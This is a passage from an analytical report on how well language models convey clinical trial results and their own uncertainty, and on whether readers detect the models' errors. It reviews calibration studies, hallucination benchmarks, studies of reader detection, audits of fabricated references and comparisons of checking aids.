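| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 of 38 | 5 of 38 |

The second question asked directly for the details, some of which a short answer about a drug's benefits might reasonably leave out. Even the best model gave only about a fifth of them. Most of the models instead gave similar, general cautions for every drug. These cautions can seem suitably careful, but they leave out specific limitations, such as the lack of a comparison group in a particular drug's trial.

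These models are old, and a model with search could look up the FDA's public review documents. The information is harder to find in the documents that doctors usually read. Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *New cancer drug approvals*, found that fewer than half of the important uncertainties about new cancer drugs reached clinicians through the FDA-approved label.

The omissions may also come from an imbalance in the training text. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, that FDA labels do not have this imbalance, and that models follow the general prose. The study used multiple-choice questions about when a drug is unsafe to take, not about weaknesses in trials. If weaknesses in trials are similarly rare in general prose, a model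 answering from memory would tend to leave them out too.

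## Whether wrong answers carry a warning

Regulators record uncertainty about the evidence. Readers also need a warning when the model itself may be wrong, so that they know to look the figure up.

### Signs of doubt

A model can signal uncertainty by hedging, giving a confidence percentage or declining to answer. Users can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree.

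| Signal | Example for the first invented trial | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | "The risk ratio was probably about 0.7." | "Probably" has no fixed meaning, and the doubt may be about the evidence |
| Stated percentage | "0.71, with 80% confidence" | The percentage may have little to do with accuracy |
| Abstention | "I don't know this trial's result." | The model may be avoiding a sensitive topic, not admitting a gap in its knowledge |
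| Disagreement between repeated answers | 0.71, then 0.64, then 0.80 | A model can repeat the same wrong answer every time |

Asking a model the same question several times can expose a guess that looks certain on its own. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. None of the answers was hedged, and only the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing. Agreement is less informative, because a model that has learned an outdated figure may give it consistently.

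A model can also signal uncertainty by leaving out a detail. If it can recall that a drug reduced heart attacks but not by how much, it can report the reduction without giving a figure.

### Calibration

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is different from being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that answers 100 questions about trials with 70% confidence each time and gets 70 right is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 30 answers are wrong.

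| Model | Stated confidence | Average confidence | Calibrated? | Does confidence help to find the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every answer | 70% | Yes | No |
| B | 99% for the 70 right answers, 90% for the 30 wrong ones | 96.3% | No | Yes, all of them |
| C | 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 50% for the other 50 (25 right) | 70% | Yes | Yes, most of them |

Model A's confidence is accurate on average but doesn't show a reader which answers to check. Model B's confidence is far too high, but all its errors are among the answers marked 90%, so a reader who knew this could find them by checking those answers. With model C, checking the 50 answers with the lowest confidence would catch 25 of the 30 errors. Its confidence averages about 76% when it is right and 57% when it is wrong.

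Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), measured this gap in 12 models. They took 655 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams in five specialties and had GPT-4 reword each one twice, which made 1,965 questions. For each question, the model chose an answer and divided 100% of confidence among the four options. These are some of the results:

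| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Average confidence across the 12 models was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The paper's abstract gives differences of 0.6 to 5.4 points for individual models, but its tables show a wider range. Llama-3-70B was 5.9 points more confident when it was right, while four models were up to 1.9 points more confident when they were wrong.

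Like model A, Qwen2-72B has an average confidence close to its accuracy, but it is almost as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Matching averages are only a minimal test of calibration, yet for Gemini and Qwen2-7B, average confidence and accuracy differed by more than 25 points. Less accurate models also tended to be more confident (a correlation of −0.40), so a user who chose between two models' answers by their stated confidence would often have picked the worse model.

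GPT-4o's average confidence was 5.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This gap was statistically significant but of little practical use because confidence varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for right answers and 14 for wrong ones. If those figures describe the spread across individual answers and the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen right answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

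All 12 models are now old, and picking one of four options is easier than recalling a trial's hazard ratio. But newer models can also be overconfident about trials. Claude Sonnet 5's ranges for trial results were too narrow in Koyun's test, and the models in Fezzi's audit claimed to recognise far more trials than they could identify.

### How often medical chatbots decline

Five chatbots refused to answer only two of 250 health questions and included few caveats in their answers, according to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, BMJ Group's press release on an audit in the journal BMJ Open. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. These topics suggest that the refusals were due to the risk of harmful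 advice rather than uncertainty about the answer.

CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that two experts in each subject rated the chatbots' answers. They considered 49.6% problematic, meaning that an answer could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

That percentage does not measure how often the chatbots were wrong without warning, because an incomplete answer could count as problematic without containing a false statement, and the published summaries do not give how many problematic answers had a caveat. The researchers also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which may have made the results worse than in ordinary use. The finding that the chatbots rarely refused to answer, with two refusals in 250, is more certain, although newer versions have since replaced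 those chatbots.

eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports that the audit found hedging that created a false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. If a chatbot answers that an ineffective cancer treatment "may help some people", the hedge makes a false claim sound careful. A study that counted every "may" as a warning would record this wrong answer as carrying one, although the hedge would not help the reader.

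More recent models differ in how often they leave out references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) examined the references that three models gave in answers about rosacea, a skin condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. The other two always gave some, but ChatGPT-5.2 invented 18.2% to 50.0% of its references and DeepSeek-V3.2 invented 10.0% to 58.3%, depending on the question set. An answer without references is harder to check, but the reader can see that they are missing.

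### Why models make errors that look like facts

Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offer a two-part explanation. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the second concerns the further training that developers use to make the model more helpful and accurate.

The argument about pretraining starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random, plausible falsehoods. A model can sort them if the tester accepts every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

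rate of false statements produced ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. For birthdays, the middle term is small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If a model cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones at all, it misclassifies up to half of the statements, and the formula then gives a rate of false statements close to 100%.

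A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if it appears in the training text. The model has to guess the birthdays it never saw, and a method devised by Alan Turing estimates how often these will come up. In a random sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

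The exact result also subtracts some small corrections. With N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For 100 million examples and a share of 20%, the corrections before δ are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a model with a δ of zero has a minimum error rate of about 18%. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, when a model gives a whole group of statements too much probability, scaling that probability down reduces its prediction error. Calibration here refers to the model's internal probabilities, which can be quite different from the percentage it states in an answer.

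Some trial details, such as a registry number or the second decimal of a hazard ratio, are like birthdays in that a model can't infer them from other facts. The theorem applies less well to questions about the direction of an effect, because models can often infer the direction.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers could in principle train a model to answer "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.3, while an abstention scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

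They propose that each question should state how confident the model must be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score of a guess is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
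|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3. An abstention always scores zero, so a model that is 60% sure should answer when the penalty is 1 and decline when it is 3. Stating the threshold also makes comparisons between models fairer. If a test doesn't state its penalty, one model may abstain more often than another only because their answers reflect different assumptions about the penalty.

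One objection is that the theory does not deal with truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper partly avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start and assuming that the training text contains only valid ones. Real training text contains mistakes, but Kalai and colleagues reply that these would raise the error rate, so a minimum rate still holds.

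The theorem also does not make errors inevitable in finished chatbots, because its bound applies only to models that imitate their training text well. A program that looked up a fixed list of correct answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would imitate that text poorly. Post-training can move a model away from imitation, which is why the argument about grading matters.

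A model with search can find a ratio it never learned, which weakens the argument about missing facts. Kalai and colleagues respond that the same grading still rewards a guess when the search fails.

The case is weakest on the size of the effect. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trying to maximise its score should never abstain when wrong answers carry no penalty, but they did not train models under different scoring rules to measure how much the rules change behaviour. Other parts of post-training could matter too, such as human raters' preference for confident answers. The paper's analysis also sorts answers only as correct, wrong or "I don't know", which leaves out hedged answers and treats small and large mistakes alike.

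### AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including health, law and science. Models answer from memory and are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the correct value is 24.8, for example, "25" counts as partially correct.

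With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstained answers, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The index corresponds to a penalty of 1, so guessing pays if the model is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, which is not the chance that a user receives a wrong answer. That chance is:

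share of all answers that are wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

In the original results, GPT-5 at high reasoning had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of questions incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered about 22% of questions incorrectly. Its index was therefore higher, at about −6 compared with −10 for GPT-5.

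A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the scoring but note that no model came close to declining everything, as even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer can hide a change in a model's behaviour. In a later comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. From these figures, the newer model answered about 23.8% of questions wrongly and the older one 22.0%. The newer model got about 1.8 more questions in a hundred right and 1.8 more wrong, so its index stayed the same.

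### What a 57% hallucination rate means

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, omits many that had become too easy, and produces scores that are not comparable with those from version 1. The index is now called the Net Score.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest Net Score, 67. The Net Score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of the model's responses are wrong. The other 9% are partially correct or abstentions. The hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of responses that are not fully correct, is therefore about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

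A user would get a wrong answer to about one question in eight, although when the model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it declines. This hallucination rate is high partly because the model answers so many questions correctly. If it correctly answered one more question in every hundred that it now declines, the number of wrong answers would stay at 12, but the hallucination rate would rise to 12 ÷ 20, or 60%.

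This oddity also affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The extra correct answer would add 0.10 points through accuracy and subtract 0.14 through the hallucination rate, so the model's score would fall slightly.

Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting have the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%, so at most about 4% of all their answers can be wrong, whatever their accuracy. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 have the three highest Net Scores (67, 65 and 64), so neither Gemini model scores above 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, this means that each has an accuracy of at most about 66% and must decline or only partially answer at least about a third of the questions.

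A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by the 1.7 billion parameters in its name. It presumably knows far fewer of the answers than larger models do and declines most of the questions.

For a direct comparison, suppose that Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is 60%. That figure is an assumption chosen for illustration.

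| Result per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 60% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 60 |
| Wrong | 12 | 1.6 |
| Partially correct or declined | 9 | 38.4 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 67 | 58.4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 43 | 55.2 |

The benchmark counts wrong answers with and without a hedge together, so Claude's rate of unhedged wrong answers in this test is at most 12%. The questions cover many subjects and were not written to test knowledge of trial results, so the rate for trial results could be higher or lower.

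On these figures, Claude scores higher than Gemini if the scoring deducts less than about 1.8 points for each wrong answer, and Gemini scores higher if it deducts more. Someone who looks up every figure before using it is harmed little by Claude's errors and benefits from its 19 extra correct answers. A doctor who copies figures straight into a letter would be safer with Gemini, which declines to answer more often.

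## Whether readers notice wrong answers

A wrong answer without a warning does little harm if the reader suspects an error and looks up the figure. How often readers do this depends on what they know, the kind of error, and whether they are looking for one.

### Measuring detection

The share of wrong answers a reader rejects and the share of right answers the reader accepts together show how well the reader can tell the two apart. A reader who rejects few of the wrong answers is overrelying on the model, and one who accepts few of the right answers is underrelying on it. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers the reader judges correctly, combines both measures. Because most answers are usually right, it mainly reflects how readily the reader accepts right answers.

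Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about trials and gets 10 of them wrong.

| Reader | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% |
| Looks for errors | 8 of 10 | 75 of 90 | 83% |
| Rejects half at random | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 50% |

The reader who accepts everything has the best overall accuracy but misses every error. The reader who looks for errors accepts 77 answers, only two of them wrong, but also doubts 15 right ones. If a study reported results only for the wrong answers, the random reader would be shown catching half the errors, even though that reader can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

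Some experiments collect confidence ratings instead of yes-or-no judgements. Researchers can use these to calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A reader who guesses scores 0.5 and one who discriminates perfectly scores 1, regardless of how trusting they are overall.

Studies that measure only final decisions can also miss cases where readers accept wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 responses, a net gain of about 87 correct answers. This gain is the number of wrong answers the physicians corrected minus the number of right answers they gave up for the model's wrong ones. How often they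 resisted wrong advice varied greatly with the citations that came with it.

### Readers without specialist knowledge

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some of the questions were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and others were trivia.

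The researchers measured the model's confidence as the internal probability it gave to its chosen option or, for trivia, to the statement that its answer was true. Participants never saw this number. The first experiment, with 122 of the participants, used the models' ordinary explanations.

| Questions and model | Readers' AUC | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
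| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities were much more informative, but the wording of the answers conveyed little of this information. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants then chose their own answer, and 82% of the time they kept the model's. When they changed it, the model's answer had been right 39% of the time and their replacement was right 33% of the time. The models were right on about half of all the multiple-choice questions, which implies that participants rejected about 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones.

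At those rates, someone reading the 100 answers about trials would accept about 8 of the 10 errors and reject about 13 of the 90 right answers. This estimate is rough because the rates include answers whose wording the researchers had altered, and the researchers chose questions on which the models were often unsure. Readers who find errors in half the answers may also behave differently from readers who find them in one in ten.

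In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations, with medians of 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5's long and short versions. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase about its certainty, and the statistical test favoured no difference. If the same holds for research results, a paragraph on how the drug in the invented trial works would make a false ratio of 0.61 more convincing, even though the paragraph contains no evidence for or against that number.

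These models are old and the questions were general. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used medical questions but an even older model, GPT-3. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to patients, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the researchers used these ratings to sort the answers into high and low accuracy.

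The study had 300 lay participants in three experiments. In the experiment most relevant to detection, 96 readers each judged 10 answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer written by | Readers who called it valid | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |

Readers rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. They were also similarly willing to follow the advice, at 3.85 out of 5 for low-accuracy answers and 4.00 for high-accuracy ones. They found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may be why they called fewer of them valid.

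The 13% only approximates the rate at which readers detect false statements. An answer marked "maybe" three times and "yes" once counted as low accuracy, so some of the answers that readers accepted may have been vague or incomplete rather than false. Participants also had to imagine being the patient, and a real patient might take more care or have relevant experience.

Neither experiment tested answers about research data, which could be harder to judge. In one HealthTap question, an American football player asked how to tape his fingers. Most people can form some opinion of the reply, but everyday experience doesn't help them tell whether a hazard ratio is correct.

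### Readers who are not looking for errors

Participants in both experiments knew that their task was to judge answers. Most people use a chatbot to get something done, and people seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed what happens in such cases, focusing on chatbots that a company, hospital or employer offers in its own name. They ran no experiment, so they did not measure a detection rate.

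Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that studies often confuse. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may need checking, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. A doctor who doubts a ratio of 0.61 might look it up, find a similar trial by mistake and wrongly conclude that the figure is correct. Another might reject it because they generally dislike chatbots, without noticing any error.

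Almost all of the 18 studies in the review measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. As a result, when fewer people accept a wrong answer, researchers usually can't tell whether people found the error or became warier of every answer.

In *Behavioral indicators of overreliance* (2026), one of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review, 77 participants solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a model whose replies contained planted false information. Participants who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and started tasks before understanding them. They also accepted false information after hesitating over it, so doubting a reply did not always lead them to check it.

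People can also end up with a wrong answer even when the model can give the right one. In a trial by Bean and colleagues (2026), also in the review, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used its usual resources. A user's wrong decision therefore doesn't prove that the user accepted a wrong answer, so counting wrong decisions would be a misleading way to measure how often users detect wrong answers.

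Few studies have directly examined advisers backed by an organisation, so it is unknown whether a hospital's logo makes people check advice less. It is also unknown whether people check numbers more carefully than other content. Blanchard and colleagues consider this plausible, but none of the 18 studies compared kinds of content.

### What expertise changes

Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each subject. For GPT-3.5's answers, there was no clear difference between those who rated themselves above 50% (AUC 0.600) and the rest (0.579). But the ratings were participants' own estimates of their knowledge, and few participants were specialists in anything the questions covered.

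Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave experts close to the best possible chance of noticing wrong answers. In the second part of their study, ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience each chose three papers they had written and asked the system 12 questions about them. In two-hour sessions, they commented aloud on the answers, first without guidance and then with a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors.

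| Error | Experts who noted it unprompted | Experts who noted it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right general idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invented numbers | 1 | 0 |
| False citation details | 1 | 8 |

These are counts of experts, not of errors. The researchers did not plant errors or establish how many each expert had missed, so the table gives no detection rates and does not show that experts overlook nine in ten invented numbers. Most experts may have seen none, and wrong values could also count as wrong details, which eight experts noted without help.

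The result for citations is firmer, because eight experts found false details in them when they used the checklist. Only one had set out to check the citations before that. The experts missed these errors because they did not look for them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that they were short of time and did not know that models often get citations wrong.

The experts were good at catching mistakes that conflicted with their understanding of the subject. When one asked what a diffractive optic is, the answer listed reflection, refraction and absorption among the ways it works. The expert objected that such a device works by diffraction, as its name implies. Another question asked how people make the device, but the answer gave mostly true statements about its properties instead. A reader new to the field could easily have accepted both answers.

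A cardiologist would probably also notice if a chatbot got the direction of a famous trial's result wrong. Knowing cardiology helps less in choosing between ratios of 0.61 and 0.71, since both are plausible for a heart drug. Most doctors also ask about trials that other people ran, so they lack the advantage of Martin-Boyle's experts, who had written the papers themselves.

Experts may also make the same mistake as a model. In the psychology articles that Murphy and colleagues examined, most authors treated a non-significant result as the absence of an effect. A researcher who reads results that way has no reason to object when a chatbot does the same. However, spin affected clinicians and cancer researchers much less than it affected the models that Yun and colleagues tested. Expertise thus seems to help more with some types of error than with others.

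In a small comparison by Shekar and colleagues, six physicians who did not know who had written the answers rated AI and doctors' answers about equally accurate, while three who did know rated the AI answers lower. The two groups were made up of different physicians, so personal differences could explain some of the contrast. Even if knowing the source caused the lower ratings, a physician who marked down every AI answer would reject right answers along with wrong ones.

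Few studies appear to have directly tested whether readers notice wrong answers about trial results. The physician studies concern general medical questions or diagnosis. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a randomised trial in physicians trained in AI literacy, *Automation bias in large language model-assisted diagnostic reasoning*, but that trial also concerns diagnosis. To measure detection properly, researchers would have to plant known errors in answers about trials, such as a swapped ratio or a false claim of significance, and mix them with correct answers for clinicians and statisticians to judge. Detection rates for lay readers can't stand in for those of specialists, who know more about the subject and check answers differently.

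### Fabricated references in published papers

Experts can miss AI errors in their ordinary work. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes the case of Maxim Topaz, who leads a team developing AI for health care at Columbia University. He used an AI tool to polish a manuscript, and the tool inserted a reference to a source that does not exist. Topaz learned of it only when the journal asked about it.

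In *Fabricated citations* (2026), a research letter in The Lancet, Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that by 2025 the rate was one in 458, and that over roughly the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277. That is an increase from about 0.04% to 0.36% of papers, so the problem is growing fast but still affects a small minority.

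The researchers compared the title of each reference with the database record for its identifier. If the titles didn't match, they searched for the reference's title in four databases, including Google Scholar, and flagged the reference as fabricated if none of them contained it. They flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references, in 2,810 papers. The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven flagged references was not a fabrication.

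The researchers did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed, and they left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes. They also could not establish what caused the fabrications. AI tools are an obvious possible cause, but paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and deliberate misconduct can produce the same result. In one 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references that the researchers could check were fabricated. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, which fits careless use of AI better than wholesale fraud.

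Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a similar rise by another method. They searched for the titles of 111 million references and measured how far the share with no match had risen above its level before chatbots became common. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of social science preprints (papers posted before peer review).

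The rise in fabricated references is better established than their number, because the two audits disagree widely on the number. Topaz's figures for late 2025 work out at roughly 0.013% of the references checked, about a twentieth of Zhao's estimate for the same archive. Topaz and colleagues confirmed individual fabrications among references with an identifier, while Zhao and colleagues inferred a total from the unexplained excess.

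Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references pass moderation at the preprint server arXiv, although its moderators do not set out to check reference lists. They then checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained. Journals may do somewhat better than this suggests, because the comparison leaves out any preprints they rejected.

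Specialists in the technology also miss fabricated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found non-existent references in nearly 300 papers from three leading language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number of fabricated references at a major computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

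Authors missed all of these references, and reviewers and editors missed most of them. A search for the title would have exposed nearly all of them, so most likely nobody searched. But the audits cannot give a detection rate, because they count only the fabrications that were published. They omit the one in Topaz's own manuscript, and nobody knows how many others authors or journals removed before publication.

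Corrections after publication also seem to be rare. Bove reports that 98.4% of the affected papers had not been retracted when Topaz and colleagues did their audit. That figure may overstate how many errors went unnoticed, since a journal that finds one false reference in an otherwise sound paper may correct the reference without retracting the paper.

The audits contain no evidence on how many published papers misstate a hazard ratio, a p-value or a trial's conclusion. A program can check whether millions of cited titles exist, but to catch a wrong ratio attributed to a real trial, a reader has to open the paper, find the right outcome and time point, and compare the numbers. Zhao and colleagues consider real citations that do not support the claim both more common and harder to detect than invented titles. Authors who do not check whether a paper exists are unlikely to have checked its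 figures, but a reviewer who ignores the reference list might still question a surprising effect size. The rate of invented titles therefore can't be used as an estimate of the rate of wrong figures.

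## Checking aids that show or explain the source

A fabricated reference can get published because nobody searches for its title. Checking a figure takes more work than searching for a title, so many chatbots and research tools now show some evidence alongside their answers. These aids differ in how much checking they leave to the reader.

Suppose a chatbot answers that the risk ratio in the first invented trial was 0.61, although the paper gives 0.71.

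| Aid | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|
| Full document | Find the right outcome, time point and groups, then compare the figures |
| Retrieved passages | Compare the figures, and notice if the software picked the wrong passages |
| Citation or link | Decide to open it, then do everything the full document requires |
| Search results | Choose a reliable page about the right trial, then compare the figures |
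| Model-written explanation | Find another way to check the figure, since the explanation may repeat the mistake |

Readers can see the error immediately if they are shown the passage that contains "0.71". If they are given only a link, they have to open it to find the error, and even a real citation may not support the sentence it is attached to. Some tools also show how they selected their evidence. FD-SCoPE, for example, shows its queries.

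### The CSIRO experiment

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three of these aids on a task close to checking research data. In the study, 162 members of the public in the United States each judged 15 answers that a model had extracted from three articles for general readers about research on threatened animals. For each article, the answers covered the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

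The model, GPT-OSS 20B, had extracted everything correctly, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong answers. On average, 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong. One article reported that leaving food out for predators cut predation on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%, and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong answer was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

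The researchers randomly assigned 54 participants to each aid. Only one group could search and scroll through the full article. The second group saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by the same model.

| Result | Full document | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
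| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy and were about equally confident in their judgements, but they differed much more in how often they accepted answers. The explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right. Irons and colleagues found that this group was significantly worse at detecting wrong answers.

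The averages are enough to estimate how many wrong answers each group accepted. Let R be the share of right answers that participants accepted and W the share of wrong ones. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, then:

acceptance = 0.70 × R + 0.30 × W

accuracy = 0.70 × R + 0.30 × (1 − W)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives:

W = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.30) ÷ 0.60

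For the explanation group, W is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or about 60%. Adding the two lines gives R = (acceptance + accuracy − 0.30) ÷ 1.40. These are calculated estimates that the researchers did not report. They depend only slightly on the assumption of exactly 30%, since a true share of 28% or 32% would change W by about two percentage points at most.

The estimates can be applied to a chatbot that answers 100 questions about trials and gets 10 of them wrong.

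| Estimate | Full document | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Share of right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 10 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 90 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 1.7 |

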